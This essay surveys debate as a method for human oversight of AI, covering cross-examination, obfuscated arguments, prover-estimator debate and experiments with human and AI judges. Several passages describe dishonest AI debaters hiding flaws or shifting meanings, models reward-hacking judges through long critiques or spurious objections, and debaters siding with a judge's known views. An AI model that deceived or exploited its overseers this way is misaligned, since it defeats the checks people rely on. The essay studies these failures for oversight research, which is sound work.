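The team's new rules forced the debate towards one small claim. In each round, both debaters simultaneously wrote an argument of two to four claims in at most 250 characters. Each then wrote objections to the other's argument, also within 250 characters, and their opponent conceded or challenged each objection. One challenged objection became the subject of the next round, a step called recursion, and whoever won that round won the whole debate. The team let the dishonest debater choose the objection to make the test harder.

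The debate ends when it reaches a fixed depth or when no challenged objections remain. The judge then decides the last dispute, assuming that exactly one debater is honest, so clear evidence that a debater has lied is enough to decide against them.

Instead of making an argument, a debater may cross-examine the opponent by writing a question of up to 200 characters about any of the opponent's earlier statements. A copy of the opponent from just after that statement replies in up to 200 characters. The judge sees the exchange only if a debater quotes it.

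Barnes and colleagues illustrate this with a false claim that there are nine prime numbers up to 20, when there are eight. By the second round, the dishonest debater claims that there are five primes up to 10, two of them "between 5 and 10". It gets this total by counting 5 twice, once in each half of the range. The honest debater asks a copy what "between" means, and it answers "greater than 5 and at most 10". Only 7 fits, so the claim about two primes is false, and the debate moves to that claim. If the copy had included 5, the honest debater would have objected that the two halves overlap.

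The method works because the copy does not know which part of the argument the honest debater will attack. In the iceberg debate, the honest debater can ask whether "the iceberg's displacement" covers the ice and air or only the ice. If the copy says only the ice, the honest debater attacks the step from there to the water spilling over. If it says both, the honest debater attacks the claim that the iceberg sinks lower, since the air in it escapes. If different copies give different answers, the honest debater can quote the contradiction. If the dishonest debater refuses to answer, the honest debater rephrases the question and, if that fails, quotes the refusal.

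The same question can expose a tacit premise in the data-cleaning case. Suppose the agent argues that the dropped rows are noise, and that dropping noise does not affect the results. "Noise" could mean rows that failed a format check, or rows scattered evenly across the hospitals. If the agent means the first, the rows may be noise, but it doesn't follow that dropping them leaves the results unchanged. If it means the second, dropping them would do little harm, but someone has to check which hospitals they came from. When a reviewer objects before asking what "noise" meant, the agent may choose whichever meaning answers the objection. A copy of the agent that has not seen the objection can't do this, so its answer is better evidence of what the approval depended on.

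However, if the agent never had either meaning in mind, the copy might make up its answer on the spot. Asking several copies can help detect this. If six of ten copies choose one meaning and four choose the other, the agent probably had no settled view, and a reviewer would want to see all ten answers. The debate rules instead let a debater ask about ten times and choose which answer to show. This is also risky for honest debaters, because if each copy has a 5% chance of giving a careless answer, there is about a 40% chance that at least one of ten will, and the opponent can show that one.

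### What the human experiments showed

People cannot be copied, so the team needed substitutes. In one version, a debater who got a surprising answer could go back to the relevant round, have the opponent settle on an answer, and replay the debate from there. This depended on good faith, since a losing debater could keep going back. In another version, which the team had not tried when they published, each debater would have a teammate outside the room who would see the debate only up to the disputed statement and then answer the question.

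Barnes and colleagues report that cross-examination seemed to help in practice. They support this with a handful of examples but give no count of correct judgments to compare with the 90% target. They also invented and revised the rules while running most of the debates themselves, which is a sensible way to find failures but does not show how often the final rules work. Their judges would not usually have had strong opinions about icebergs, whereas people often have them about political or medical questions.

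Barnes and colleagues were also unsure how AI systems would behave if trained under these rules. A dishonest debater does best if its copies agree with each other but the opponent, which is another copy of the same model, can't predict them. They compared this to rock-paper-scissors between two teams of identical players, in which teammates must make the same move but have no secret way to agree on it. They suspected that no stable strategy exists, so training might produce strange behaviour.

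The instruction that exactly one debater is honest also limits how well the method applies to ordinary review, where an agent and its reviewer may both be sincere but use "noise" differently. Cross-examination can still show what each means, but a judge who treats every inconsistency as evidence of lying could punish someone who had not thought about the question.

### From PSPACE to NEXP

There is also a mathematical argument for cross-examination, which is that it probably widens the range of problems a judge with limited time could settle if both debaters played perfectly. Without it, the judge could settle the problems in PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory but may take a very long time to finish. Cross-examination extends this to NEXP, the class of problems for which every correct "yes" has a proof that a computer can check, though the proof may be exponentially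 long. NEXP contains all of PSPACE, and computer scientists generally believe it is larger.

Suppose the dishonest debater gives a false result for a computation with 2^40 (about a trillion) steps. If the contents of the computer's memory are short enough to write down, an ordinary debate can find the error. The dishonest debater states what the memory contained halfway through, and the honest debater chooses the half that contains a mistake. After 40 rounds, the judge has only one step to check.

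If the memory holds more than the judge can read, the debaters can only describe it vaguely. As with the iceberg, the dishonest debater can then reinterpret the vague description of the midpoint to fit whichever half the honest debater challenges.

Cross-examination stops the dishonest debater from changing their account undetected as the dispute moves. The honest debater can ask a copy of the dishonest debater, taken from the start of the debate, for a single digit of the memory at any step. The copy does not know where the dispute has gone, so its answers work like an enormous document that the dishonest debater wrote in advance. The document must contain a mistake somewhere, and the honest debater can steer the debate to it. If the dishonest debater then describes that step differently, the copy's answer contradicts them. The judge never has to read more than a few digits.

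The copy is easy to make with language models. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) notes that querying the same model with earlier messages of the debate removed from its context is enough. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes cross-examination as erasing the opponent's memory of the debate and asking it to commit to whether a statement is true.

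The gain from PSPACE to NEXP depends on two strong assumptions. The debaters have unlimited computing power, so they can find any mistake, and the honest debater knows what the dishonest debater's copies will answer. The second assumption is plausible if both debaters are the same model. But no real person or machine has unlimited computing power, and the team soon found that this mattered in practice.

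### Arguments too large for either side to check

Barnes noticed the problem while playing both sides of a debate about how far water squirts from two pipes. She believed the distances had to be equal without friction, since otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. But Bernoulli's principle, that pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster, seemed to support an argument that one pipe squirts farther. As the honest debater, she was fairly sure this argument was wrong but could not find the flaw.

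In December 2020, Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* described this as a general weakness and called it the obfuscated arguments problem. A dishonest debater can often build an argument so large that neither side knows which step is wrong, although both know that its conclusion is false. Cross-examination doesn't help because the dishonest debater doesn't know where the flaw is either, so its copies can answer every question consistently.

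They give a recipe for such arguments in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, the dishonest debater picks a statement A that has an even chance of being true. The debater then claims that A is true, and that if A is true, so is F. Exactly one of these claims is false, but neither debater knows which. The dishonest debater can split each claim again the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, one of them false, and a debate that follows a single path has about one chance in a thousand of reaching it.

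The judge cannot reject every argument of this kind, because an honest argument, in which every step is correct, can look the same as an obfuscated one, in which almost every step is. The dishonest debater can also claim that the honest argument must contain an error somewhere. Barnes and Christiano show two honest answers to physics puzzles that each had around 30 statements, even though less than half of the argument had been written out. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest side on the final statements. If 30 independent steps each have a 99% chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is 74%. At 96% per step, it falls to 29%.

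The honest debater may have been sure of the answer for reasons other than the argument they give. Barnes and Christiano write that experts can be justifiably 90% confident in far more cases than they can explain to a layperson step by step. An expert's trained intuition may rely on concepts that the layperson lacks and that the expert trusts because of long experience. In a debate, the expert has to construct an argument that they never used to reach the answer. A debate can therefore test an argument without revealing what convinced the expert.

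The same can happen with an AI system. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains that an AI system's own reasoning may be short while the version a human could check is too long for the system to write out. If the data-cleaning program had a thousand functions, for instance, a reviewer might conclude from the results that at least one was faulty without knowing which, and the agent might not know either.

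Barnes and Christiano concluded that for debaters with realistic computing power, the range of problems shrinks from NEXP to MA, a much smaller class. Roughly, the judge can trust only conclusions that a debater could defend by writing out a complete proof for checking. Barnes and Christiano had no solution at the time.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) proposes a debate in which the critic does not have to find the flaw in an argument. One AI system, the prover, answers the question and breaks its argument into subclaims. The other, the estimator, estimates the probability that each subclaim is true. The prover then picks a subclaim whose estimate it thinks is wrong and says whether that estimate is too high or too low.

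In the next round, the prover breaks that subclaim down further and the estimator gives probabilities for the new pieces. The prover gains if these imply that the earlier probability was wrong in the direction the prover predicted, and loses if they imply the opposite. In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The prover also gets a small reward to the extent that the estimator's opening estimate favours its answer.

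Suppose a dishonest prover makes ten subclaims, one of them false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, for which the estimate is wrong by only 0.1. If it again hides an error among ten smaller claims, the next estimate is wrong by about 0.01. The prover earns almost no reward because it cannot identify a large error in the estimates. In an ordinary debate, the critic would have lost for failing to find the false subclaim.

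This also lets an intuition count without anyone putting it into words. An experienced code reviewer can often tell which parts of a program are likely to have bugs before finding any, and could express this by giving those parts low probabilities of being correct. But a judge would learn only that the estimator doubts a step, not why.

The proof guarantees that an honest prover can win only if the prover can correctly answer every subclaim it uses and its argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims cannot have a large effect on the conclusion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate stability with drug trials. Suppose that eight of twelve studies find that a drug works. At least two of the eight would have to be wrong for the majority to disappear, so the conclusion can be certain to fail only if each positive study has at least a one-in-four chance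 of being wrong. The conclusion is therefore at most four times as fragile as the individual studies, which the proof expresses as a stability of 4.

An argument with 100 steps that all have to be correct is far less stable. If exactly one step is wrong and it is equally likely to be any of them, each step has only a 1% chance of being wrong, but the conclusion always fails. This argument scores 100 on the same measure of stability, where lower is better. The guaranteed reward for honesty shrinks as this score rises and with every round of debate.

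The method therefore works well for claims that rest on many separate pieces of evidence and poorly for long chains of reasoning. The honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano published look more like chains, since an error in any one of many statements could undermine them. An honest prover whose only argument is unstable may lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this for the sake of safety, because a good estimator can still beat dishonest arguments on average, whether or not those arguments are stable.

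The proof shows that such an estimator exists and needs only moderately more computing power than the prover, but it gives no practical way to find one. The procedure in the proof needs the true answers at every step, which nobody has for the questions that matter. The bound on the estimator's size also grows more than eightfold with each extra subclaim in a round, so a round can have only a few. A July 2026 version corrects the original theorem's definition of stability.

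### When the judge lacks the concept

Debate may also fail because the judge does not understand the idea that the dispute depends on. In an online discussion of debate, a critic imagined an inventor with a large box that supposedly produces electricity forever. Your boss believes the inventor, and you have to argue the other side. You say that perpetual motion machines are impossible, but your boss has never heard this or the reasons for it. The inventor plugs in a device, which runs, and your boss finds this very convincing.

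A defender of debate replied that you could at least point out that a little electricity now is no evidence of an endless supply. You could also break your argument into smaller claims, such as that energy cannot be created, that electricity is a form of energy, and that the box has no infinite source of energy. The debate would follow whichever claim the inventor disputed, perhaps down to the result of one experiment. The boss could then decide who had won without understanding the rest of the argument.

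Another reply was to cross-examine the inventor. In these debates, you and the inventor are two copies of the same AI system, so the inventor knows what you know. A copy that has forgotten the debate should say no when asked whether perpetual motion is possible. The boss can see that the inventor's answer changes when it is selling the box, even without understanding energy.

The critic still objected that a judge might ask what energy is and be unable to follow any explanation. The critic also argued that if the debaters are copies of one system, the inventor's inconsistency could count equally against its opponent. The defender answered that an honest debater will give the same answer in every context, so inconsistency is a risk only for the dishonest side. The defender did not expect the gap between debaters and judges to be so large that some concepts could never be explained, and wanted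 developers to keep it small.

The reply about cross-examination is convincing when the inventor is lying. It does not help if the inventor sincerely believes in the box, because the copy will express the same belief. The defender did not think debate was meant to solve such cases, but many disagreements between AI systems and reviewers are of this kind. If the agent has always treated rows with odd dates as harmless, a copy with no memory of the debate will too. The copy's answer may reveal the premise, but it will not contradict the agent, so a judge who does not know why unevenly missing data are a problem will see no reason to object.

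### Tests with AI debaters

Language models can carry out a simpler kind of cross-examination. In *LM vs LM* (2023), one model questioned another about a factual claim and looked for inconsistencies in the answers. The examiners, GPT-3 and ChatGPT, asked six or seven questions on average. In about 60% of 96 sampled examinations, these included reworded versions of the original question. The examiners reached no clear decision on 9% to 15% of claims. The setup had no opposing debater and no copy of a debater from an earlier point in an argument, so these results provide little evidence about whether a model can keep shifting its meaning to escape an objection.

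Experiments on debate itself have become more encouraging since the comparison by Kenton and colleagues. In 2026, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, tested debate on code, logic and mathematics problems. Debate improved on consultancy when the judge was weaker than the debaters but still above a certain level of ability. For example, it helped when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 and when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro.

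In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Google DeepMind's alignment team trained a single model to win a judge's approval on mathematics problems. Its rewards kept rising, but its accuracy soon peaked and then fell. When two models trained by debating each other before the judge, accuracy rose along with the rewards. This supports the worry about the physicist paid for convincing answers, and suggests that an opponent can reduce the problem. Neither this comparison nor the one by Elasky and colleagues isolates the effect of questioning an earlier copy of a debater. To measure that, experimenters could run the same debates with and without such questions and plant terms whose meaning a dishonest debater could shift.

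Early results for the prover-estimator method have been weaker. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained small Llama models (1 to 8 billion parameters) as prover and estimator on questions about long passages. A stronger model checked the final claims. With the smallest models, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover received mostly negative rewards and hardly changed its behaviour. In a sample debate between 3-billion-parameter models, the subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator's probabilities were all close to 50%.

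Guan and Hou argue that small models are not the whole explanation, and that training may fail to find the honest strategies that the theory rewards. Their experiment cannot separate these causes. The largest model took four days to train for 120 steps, and they had to keep the debates shallow. The estimator did not learn reliably even when they trained it directly on the correct answers to subclaims, which is easier than the task it would face in real use. They did not include arguments with deliberately hidden flaws, so they did not test whether the method can handle obfuscation in practice.

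## Debates before judges who already hold a view

Unlike the judges of the iceberg debates, reviewers often already have opinions about the cases they check and about how far to trust the AI system. These opinions may determine their verdict before anyone presents an argument. Two research groups have tested whether debate helps such judges, and both recorded people's beliefs before giving them anything to read.

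### Mainstream and sceptical judges

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) asked 68 people in the United States to judge claims about COVID-19. Half held mainstream views, and half were sceptics who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks do not work. The 121 claims came from a dataset of claims that experts had checked against scientific articles. It was hard to guess whether they were true. For example, one claim was that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical masks.

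A judge first marked a claim as true or false and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. Two copies of the language model GPT-4o then debated the claim over three rounds, and the judge could question both. In the consultancies, a single copy advised the judge and defended the correct answer about half the time. The advisers could cite web pages, including pages of misinformation, but the judge could not see the pages. After about 11 minutes, the judge marked the claim again. The AI advisers argued whichever side they were assigned, so the real disagreement was between the judges and the experts who had checked the claims.

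There were 448 sessions of each kind. The table gives the share of correct verdicts.

| Judges | Before debate | After debate | Before consultancy | After consultancy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% |
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% |

Debate made both mainstream and sceptical judges about seven points more accurate in a study by Rahman and colleagues, who conclude that it helped mainstream judges most. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate after debates than after consultancies, while the difference for sceptics was 4.7 points and not statistically significant (p = 0.2). The difference was larger for mainstream judges only because consultancy made them less accurate.

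Most of the loss in judges' accuracy came from consultants who argued for the wrong answer. Mainstream judges who started with the right answer and faced such a consultant still had it at the end in only 39.5% of 76 sessions, while sceptics in the same position kept it in 60.9% of 64 sessions. The mainstream judges may have trusted the AI system more, or anything that cited sources, but the experiment did not measure trust. When a consultant disagreed with them, judges ended up adopting the consultant's answer in about 60% of sessions, which seems to contradict Rahman and colleagues' claim that a consultant's disagreement often triggers resistance.

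The sceptics' beliefs about the pandemic had little effect on their first verdicts, which were almost as accurate as those of the mainstream judges. Someone who thinks masks are useless can still believe that a cloth mask is worse than a surgical one. The survey recorded a view that the judges held, but that view was probably not the tacit premise behind most of their verdicts. Finding that premise would have required asking each judge what they were relying on for each claim.

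Debate also made the judges' confidence more realistic. The Brier score is the average squared difference between stated confidence and the truth, so lower is better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Debate lowered the score from 0.272 to 0.231. Consultancy raised it from 0.266 to 0.335, so the judges would have scored better by always answering 50%. Neither method corrected most firm errors. Of the judges who began with a wrong answer and at least 70% confidence, a third corrected it after a debate and 42% after a consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance.

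The order of the sessions and the selection of judges weaken the comparison. All the consultancies came first, and Rahman and colleagues then picked 51 of the 68 judges for the debates, preferring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained themselves well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and perhaps more careful. They knew little more about the claims, since their first answers were only slightly more accurate, but they may have been better at questioning an AI adviser. The conference version of *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* adds claims about climate change and reports that debate outperformed consultancy by 4 to 10 points across the two subjects.

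Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the debates while imitating each human judge's age, politics and beliefs about COVID-19. When the debaters knew whom they were addressing, these simulated judges were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 70.1% for the human judges. However, they were poor predictors of what the people they imitated would decide. After debates, they agreed with those people's verdicts only 66.1% of the time, slightly less than GPT-4o did without a persona (67.9%).

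### Whether the belief moved or only the verdict

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people and gave each only one case, which avoids practice effects. They wrote questions about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know much about, such as supersonic aircraft and mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of ordinary biological molecules). About half of the participants began with a correct general belief about their topic and half with a false one.

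Each participant chose between two specific statements, one true and one false. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then defended the statements in three turns of up to 100 words each, without knowing what the participant believed. After reading the debate, the participant chose again.

Judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate (p = .028). In a separate group that had a consultancy instead, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The improvement after debate is encouraging but less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing. If these judges had ignored the debate and guessed again, their accuracy would probably have risen to about 50%. The percentages fit 38 and then 53 correct answers from 92 people, and in a group that small the margin of error on 57.6% is about ten points either way. The nine-point difference between the two groups' final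 scores could also be due to chance.

The most interesting part of the experiment tests whether a debate changes the belief behind a judge's wrong answer or only the answer. A judge who accepts the winning side's answer but keeps that belief will make the same kind of mistake on the next case.

Suppose a judge believes that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed. If asked about American policy in the 1970s, the judge will probably choose the statement that it concerned exploratory research over the true statement that it restricted an existing market. A debate persuades the judge that the market existed. Carro and colleagues then ask whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. The judge should choose the commercial flight if they now accept that these aircraft carried paying passengers, but may still choose the test flight if they accepted only the point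 about policy.

In this condition, accuracy was 50.6% on the question before the debate and 58.4% on the related question afterwards. Carro and colleagues describe this as the benefit of debate transferring to related subtopics, but the numbers are not evidence of transfer. The test comparing the final score with guessing gave p = 1.0 after a correction for running many tests, which raises each p-value up to a maximum of 1. Some benefit may have transferred, but this result would be unsurprising if every judge had guessed. The 95% confidence interval for the final score runs from 49% to 67%.

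Carro and colleagues also point out that judges did about as well on the related question (58.4%) as other judges did on the debated one (57.6%). If the debate had changed only the verdict, one would expect a gap. However, the interval for the difference runs from 15 points in one direction to 13 in the other. With no transfer, the judges would have scored about 50% on the related question, and the resulting eight-point gap fits easily inside that interval. The rise from 50.6% is no better evidence, because it compares answers to two different questions, and the second may have been easier.

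A stronger test would use more judges, ask all of them both questions before and after the debate, and give some of them a debate about an unrelated topic instead. The idea is worth pursuing because it checks for a tacit premise without requiring the judge to put it into words. In the data-cleaning case, a debate might persuade the reviewer to reject the change because most of the dropped rows came from one hospital. If the reviewer is then shown a different change that drops patients from one age group, and approves it without asking which patients it drops, the debate corrected the verdict but not the assumption behind it.

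### AI judges

Results for language models in the same experiment were mixed. Most of the larger models were right about 85% of the time or more before the debate, probably because the facts were in their training data. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant, and the accuracy of the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72% to 48%.

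To imitate biased judges, Carro and colleagues instructed models to hold either the true or the false general belief. With the false one, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 13% of questions correctly before the debate and only 8% after it. Gemini 2.5 Pro improved, but only from 4% to 20%. It is hard to know what these figures show about belief, because the instructions told the model both to answer authentically from the assigned perspective and to revise it for sufficiently strong reasons. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may see a conflict between the two. A model that stays wrong may just be following the instruction to keep to its assigned perspective, which a person with a false belief about supersonic aircraft has not been given.

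### What juries add

Judges with different biases might correct each other. If three judges err independently and are each right 60% of the time, their majority vote is right 64.8% of the time. If each is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 35.2% of the time, so voting makes a widespread error worse.

Carro and colleagues combined their human judges' answers into majority votes and found that accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. When they gave more weight to confident judges, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%. These are the largest gains in the study, but the starting points were again low. Individual judges from the same pool were right 61.3% of the time after a debate, so voting added only one to four points. Confidence was a useful guide to accuracy, since judges who were at least 75% confident after the debate were right 74% of the time.

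Talking to each other did not make the human judges more accurate. After reading the debate, they discussed the case for up to ten minutes in groups of two to four, led by a neutral coordinator. Their accuracy was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it. With discussion with two AI models, accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, but the increase was not significant.

Discussion among AI judges could do harm. Carro and colleagues built panels of three or seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 and assigned beliefs so that either the true one or the false one had a majority of one. After the debate, judges in the minority were much more likely to change their answer than those in the majority (25.1% against 8.2% in panels of three). When the panel had to reach a consensus, 53.8% of minority judges yielded to the majority. Requiring consensus reduced accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%.

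Judges who held the true belief, whom Carro and colleagues call grounded, changed their minds more often than judges who held the false one. In panels of three, 25.8% of grounded judges in the minority abandoned the right answer, while 17.7% of mistaken judges in the minority adopted it. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Lower confidence does not explain the difference, because the grounded judges were slightly more confident on average.

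Most of the switching looks like conformity, since judges on both sides were more likely to switch when outnumbered. To explain the difference between the sides, Carro and colleagues suggest that the false position may have been more persuasive, or that the copies with the false belief may have held to their instructions more firmly. The second explanation seems at least as likely. In the panels of three, reading the debate had already reduced the mistaken judges' accuracy from 10.9% to 3.9%, so they were following their instructions over good arguments before any discussion began. The difference between the sides in these panels was also not statistically significant once Carro and colleagues accounted for confidence.

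When the panels contained different models with different personas, the pattern reversed. In panels of seven, 11.1% of grounded minority judges switched to the majority view, compared with 27.8% of mistaken ones, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. Carro and colleagues varied the models and the personas together, so their results don't show which caused the reversal. In either case, a unanimous panel may have started with one dissenter who was right.

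### Looking for confirmation

A judge may also have a prior belief about the AI system, usually that it is right most of the time. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) examines how this belief affects people who try to check the system's answers. Confirmation bias is the tendency to favour information that supports one's existing beliefs.

In the main experiment, 106 freelancers answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and translation into Lojban, an invented language. For each question, they gave a probability for each answer, read the answer from a 2023 version of GPT-4, and gave a new probability. They knew the model was correct "most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online and gave a final probability. Half of them also received a list of questions from the model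 meant to help them check its answer.

The model was right 75% of the time. The participants were right 74% of the time without the list and 73% with it, so their research did not improve on copying the model. When the model was wrong, they became more confident in its answer after reading it, and again after doing their own research. The research was still of some use, because their confidence rose less than when the model was right.

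Several participants wrote that they had found nothing to contradict the model, and took this as a sign that it was right. One wrote that there was "no information which specifically disputed the answer provided by AI". They tacitly assumed that their search would have turned up any mistake. That would be reasonable if errors were easy to find, but the questions required specialist knowledge that the participants lacked. Experts later reviewed the lists of suggested questions for the twelve questions that the model got wrong, and judged that only 39% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert towards the correct answer.

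An earlier experiment by Recchia and colleagues came closer to debate. They let 192 people talk freely to an older model, GPT-3.5, about difficult questions, and showed half of them arguments that the model had written for both possible answers. The model alone scored 75%. People who saw no such arguments scored 69%, significantly worse than the model, while people who saw them scored 73%, not significantly different from the model. The arguments may have helped people a little, but people who saw them still did no better than if they had simply accepted the model's answers. The model argued each side only once, with no rebuttals, so the result is weak evidence about longer debates.

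Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in which people who could talk to a language model did better than either the model or people alone. On factual questions, conversations that ended in a correct answer were shorter on average, and people did best when they did not talk to the model at all. Recchia and colleagues suspect that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise deferred to the model. Someone who knows 20% of the answers and defers to a model that is right on 75% of the rest would score 80% without examining any arguments. The model alone would score 75% if it were equally accurate on the questions the person could answer.

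### Debaters that choose the judge's side

The AI system may also adapt to the judge. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), Carro, Mester and colleagues gave four language models questions with no agreed answer, most of them moral dilemmas. One is whether a scientist should continue a project that the military will probably use for mass destruction. To find out what each model believed, they asked each question several times, took the most common answer, and then reworded the question. They kept the 145 questions on which all four models stayed consistent.

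The researchers then told a model that it would argue before a judge, described a judge likely to disagree with it, and asked which side it wanted to defend. For example, a model that had put duty before revenge was told that its judge was vindictive and approved of vigilantes. The models often switched to the side the judge would favour, but they rarely switched when they had no description of the judge (p < 0.0001 for the difference).

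Carro and colleagues interpret this as sycophancy, the habit of telling people what they want to hear. But the model was told to convince the judge, and choosing a side the judge already favours is a sensible way to do that. Either motive would have the same effect on a reviewer. If the data-cleaning agent knew that its reviewer was strict about missing patients, it might argue against its own change. The reviewer would see only agreement, and never learn that the agent normally treats rows with odd dates as noise. Asking the agent for its verdict before it knows anything about the reviewer would reduce this risk.

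Carro and colleagues also found that the models won more often when they argued for what they believed. They take this as support for the idea behind debate that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A simpler explanation is that the judge may have shared the debaters' views on questions such as whether to cheat in an exam, so a debater arguing for its own view was also arguing for the judge's. The judge was another language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, instructed to be objective and given no persona. It chose the same side of a question in about 85% of repeated debates, whichever models were arguing. A different model, asked to compare individual arguments, rated those that went against the writer's beliefs as clearer and more relevant.

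### When the judge is wrong every time

The mathematical arguments for debate assume that a judge can answer the small questions at the end of a debate, or at least that the judge's errors are random. If a judge is wrong at random one time in ten, the majority of nine independent answers will be wrong less than one time in a thousand. But a judge with a false belief gives the same wrong answer all nine times. *AI alignment is a human problem* (Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues) lists biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI.

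Even a rare error of this kind can break the guarantees, because the debaters influence which questions reach the judge. A dishonest debater who knows which questions the judge gets wrong can steer the dispute towards them. For example, a reviewer who assumes that odd dates mean corrupted rows will give that answer at the end of any debate about the hospital data, however well the honest side argued.

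One proposed fix limits the damage from the judge's errors without trying to find them. It assumes that the judge is wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob argues that it is false. Bob may replace the judge's answers with his own on any set of questions that makes up at most ε of the total. If both have unlimited computing power, Alice can win only with an argument that would survive errors in any such set.

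Suppose there are 1,000 possible questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can overrule ten answers. If Alice's whole case is that rows with odd dates are corrupt, Bob overrules that one answer and wins. She wins if her case is that the losses are spread evenly over forty hospitals and this would still hold with ten of the counts wrong. The rule favours arguments with many independent supports, much as the prover-estimator method does.

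Bob cannot list his choice for every possible question, so the proposal uses an earlier copy of him, as cross-examination does. This copy, taken from the start of the debate, considers one question at a time, with no memory of the others, and decides whether to reject the judge's answer. The organizers test the copy on a sample of questions to make sure that it does not reject too many answers.

The main difficulty is deciding which set of questions ε should be a fraction of. A judge who is wrong on 1% of everyday questions could be wrong on most of the strange ones that highly trained debaters would ask. It is also hard to measure ε where nobody knows the right answers, although a larger team with more time could check some of them. And if Bob sees the statement before he chooses, he can use his whole allowance on the few judgments the statement depends on, which would make some true statements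 impossible to defend. Even if the repair works, it protects the result from the judge's tacit premise without revealing that premise.

Diverse juries are another possible protection. Carro and colleagues report a theoretical argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata that such juries could make a judge's errors harder to exploit. The panels of identical models illustrate why diversity matters, since adding copies with the same false belief did not correct it.

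### Debate as a training signal

Developers can also use a judge's verdicts to reward a model during training. A biased judge is then more dangerous, because the model can learn from thousands of verdicts what the judge gets wrong.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested how accurate weak judges' rewards would be, without training a model on them. They offer a reason why debate helps only some of these judges. In three of five pairings of models, a critic's opinion of a proposed solution improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy. These critics were better than the judge at recognizing wrong solutions, and the judge checked what they said. In the other two pairings, judges checked far less once a critic was involved and merely reported the critic's disagreement. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule.

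In Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, an opposing critic also made it harder for a model to exploit its judge, though the gain in peak accuracy was small. The model's accuracy on the mathematics problems peaked at 74.7% when it trained with the critic and 72.6% without it. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap.

The critic could exploit the judge too. In early trials, its critiques grew longer and it won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The team solved this by limiting critiques to 50 to 150 words, but this risked cutting off explanations that a judge might need. In a similar 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues, the model's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections.

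All of these results come from tasks with checkable answers. The DeepMind team could detect the judge's weakness for long critiques by comparing its verdicts with the correct solutions. A dispute about how bad it is to lose a small hospital's patients would have no answer key, so this comparison could not reveal the same weakness there.

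## Double crux and forecasters who disagree about AI risk

In double crux, two people who disagree look for a question whose answer would change both their minds. Unlike a debate, it doesn't need a judge. Duncan Sabien described the method in 2017 for the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organization that teaches reasoning skills at workshops. CFAR teaches it for disagreements between people, and most of the arguments about whether it works come from people who have tried it with each other.

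In *Double Crux*, Sabien explains that each person looks for a crux, which here means a belief that would change their verdict if it proved false. A double crux is a claim that they disagree about and that is a crux for both of them. Ideally, they can also check whether it is true.

Suppose two teachers, Ana and Ben, disagree about whether their school should require uniforms. They first narrow the question to pupils aged 11 to 14, starting next September. Ana wants uniforms because she thinks they reduce bullying, and would drop the idea if they didn't. Ben thinks bullies would pick on shoes and phones instead, but says he would accept uniforms if bullying fell. Their double crux is whether uniforms reduce bullying. A nearby school introduced uniforms two years ago and keeps records of incidents, so Ana and Ben can check whether bullying fell there.

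Before they do, Sabien suggests that they imagine each answer and notice any hesitation. Ben imagines that bullying fell by half and finds he still objects, because some families could not afford the uniform. He had not mentioned this reason and may not have noticed it. This step does the most to bring out tacit background because it checks whether a person's verdict depends on the reason they gave. Sabien counts the conversation as a success once both people accept the same if-then statements, even if they still disagree about the facts.

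### Whether shared cruxes are common

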